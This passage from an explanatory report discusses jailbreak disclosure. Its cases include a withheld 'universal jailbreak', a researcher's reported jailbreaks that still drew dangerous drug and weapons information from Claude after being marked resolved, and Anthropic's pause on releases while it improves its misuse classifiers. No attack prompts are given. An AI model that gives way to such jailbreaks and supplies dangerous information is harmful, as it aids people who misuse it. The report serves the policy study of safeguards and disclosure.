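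The same month, Pliny the Liberator withheld a technique that he called a universal jailbreak. He may have thought it too dangerous to share, despite his strong belief in openness, or he may simply have wanted to keep it working. It's uncertain whether the technique was really universal, because outsiders can't test a secret jailbreak and, only weeks earlier, Anthropic had disputed his claim to have broken Fable 5.

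Withholding a technique keeps it from people who would copy it, but anyone who finds it independently can keep using it until the developer learns of it. In the worked example, a finder who tells nobody prevents none of the 1,200 attacker-days. Not publishing is safe only if the finder reports the technique to the developer or if nobody else is likely to discover it.

Private reporting depends on the company paying attention, and one researcher says Anthropic didn't. *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology news site iGuRu.gr, summarises his complaint. He had found seven ways to get dangerous information from language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported them, and the company marked them as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried one again with the same prompts, and it still worked. He says the company didn't answer his reports.

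This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish how useful Claude's answers were. If the answers contained only what a search engine would find, Anthropic could reasonably have given the problem a low priority, though it shouldn't then have marked it as resolved. The forbidden subjects he tested included drugs and weapons, so his findings wouldn't have fitted a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks.

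His case complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate. The jailbreak he retested was one of the two in CERT/CC's public notice. If he is right, Anthropic had both a private report and a public warning, and neither led to a lasting fix.

### Holding back the model instead

A developer can partly avoid this dilemma by not releasing a model until its safeguards are ready. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its safeguards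 and on how developers test them.

During the pause, hobbyists can't post a jailbreak for the new models and criminals can't copy one. In the example, this means there are no outside attackers while Anthropic makes its repairs.

But Anthropic also loses the public's help in finding weaknesses. The government learned of Amazon's technique three days after Fable 5's release, even though specialists had tested the model beforehand. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, access similar to its own employees'. These evaluators can investigate more deeply than a forum user can, but there are far fewer of them, and some weaknesses will probably be found only once thousands of people are experimenting.

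The pause also doesn't affect older models, open-weight models or other companies' products. Anthropic decides for itself when the classifiers are good enough, and it has a commercial reason to decide soon that they are. Amodei has suggested that Congress could let a federal agency judge when a pause is necessary. That would reduce the conflict of interest, and the agency could apply the same standard to Anthropic's competitors.
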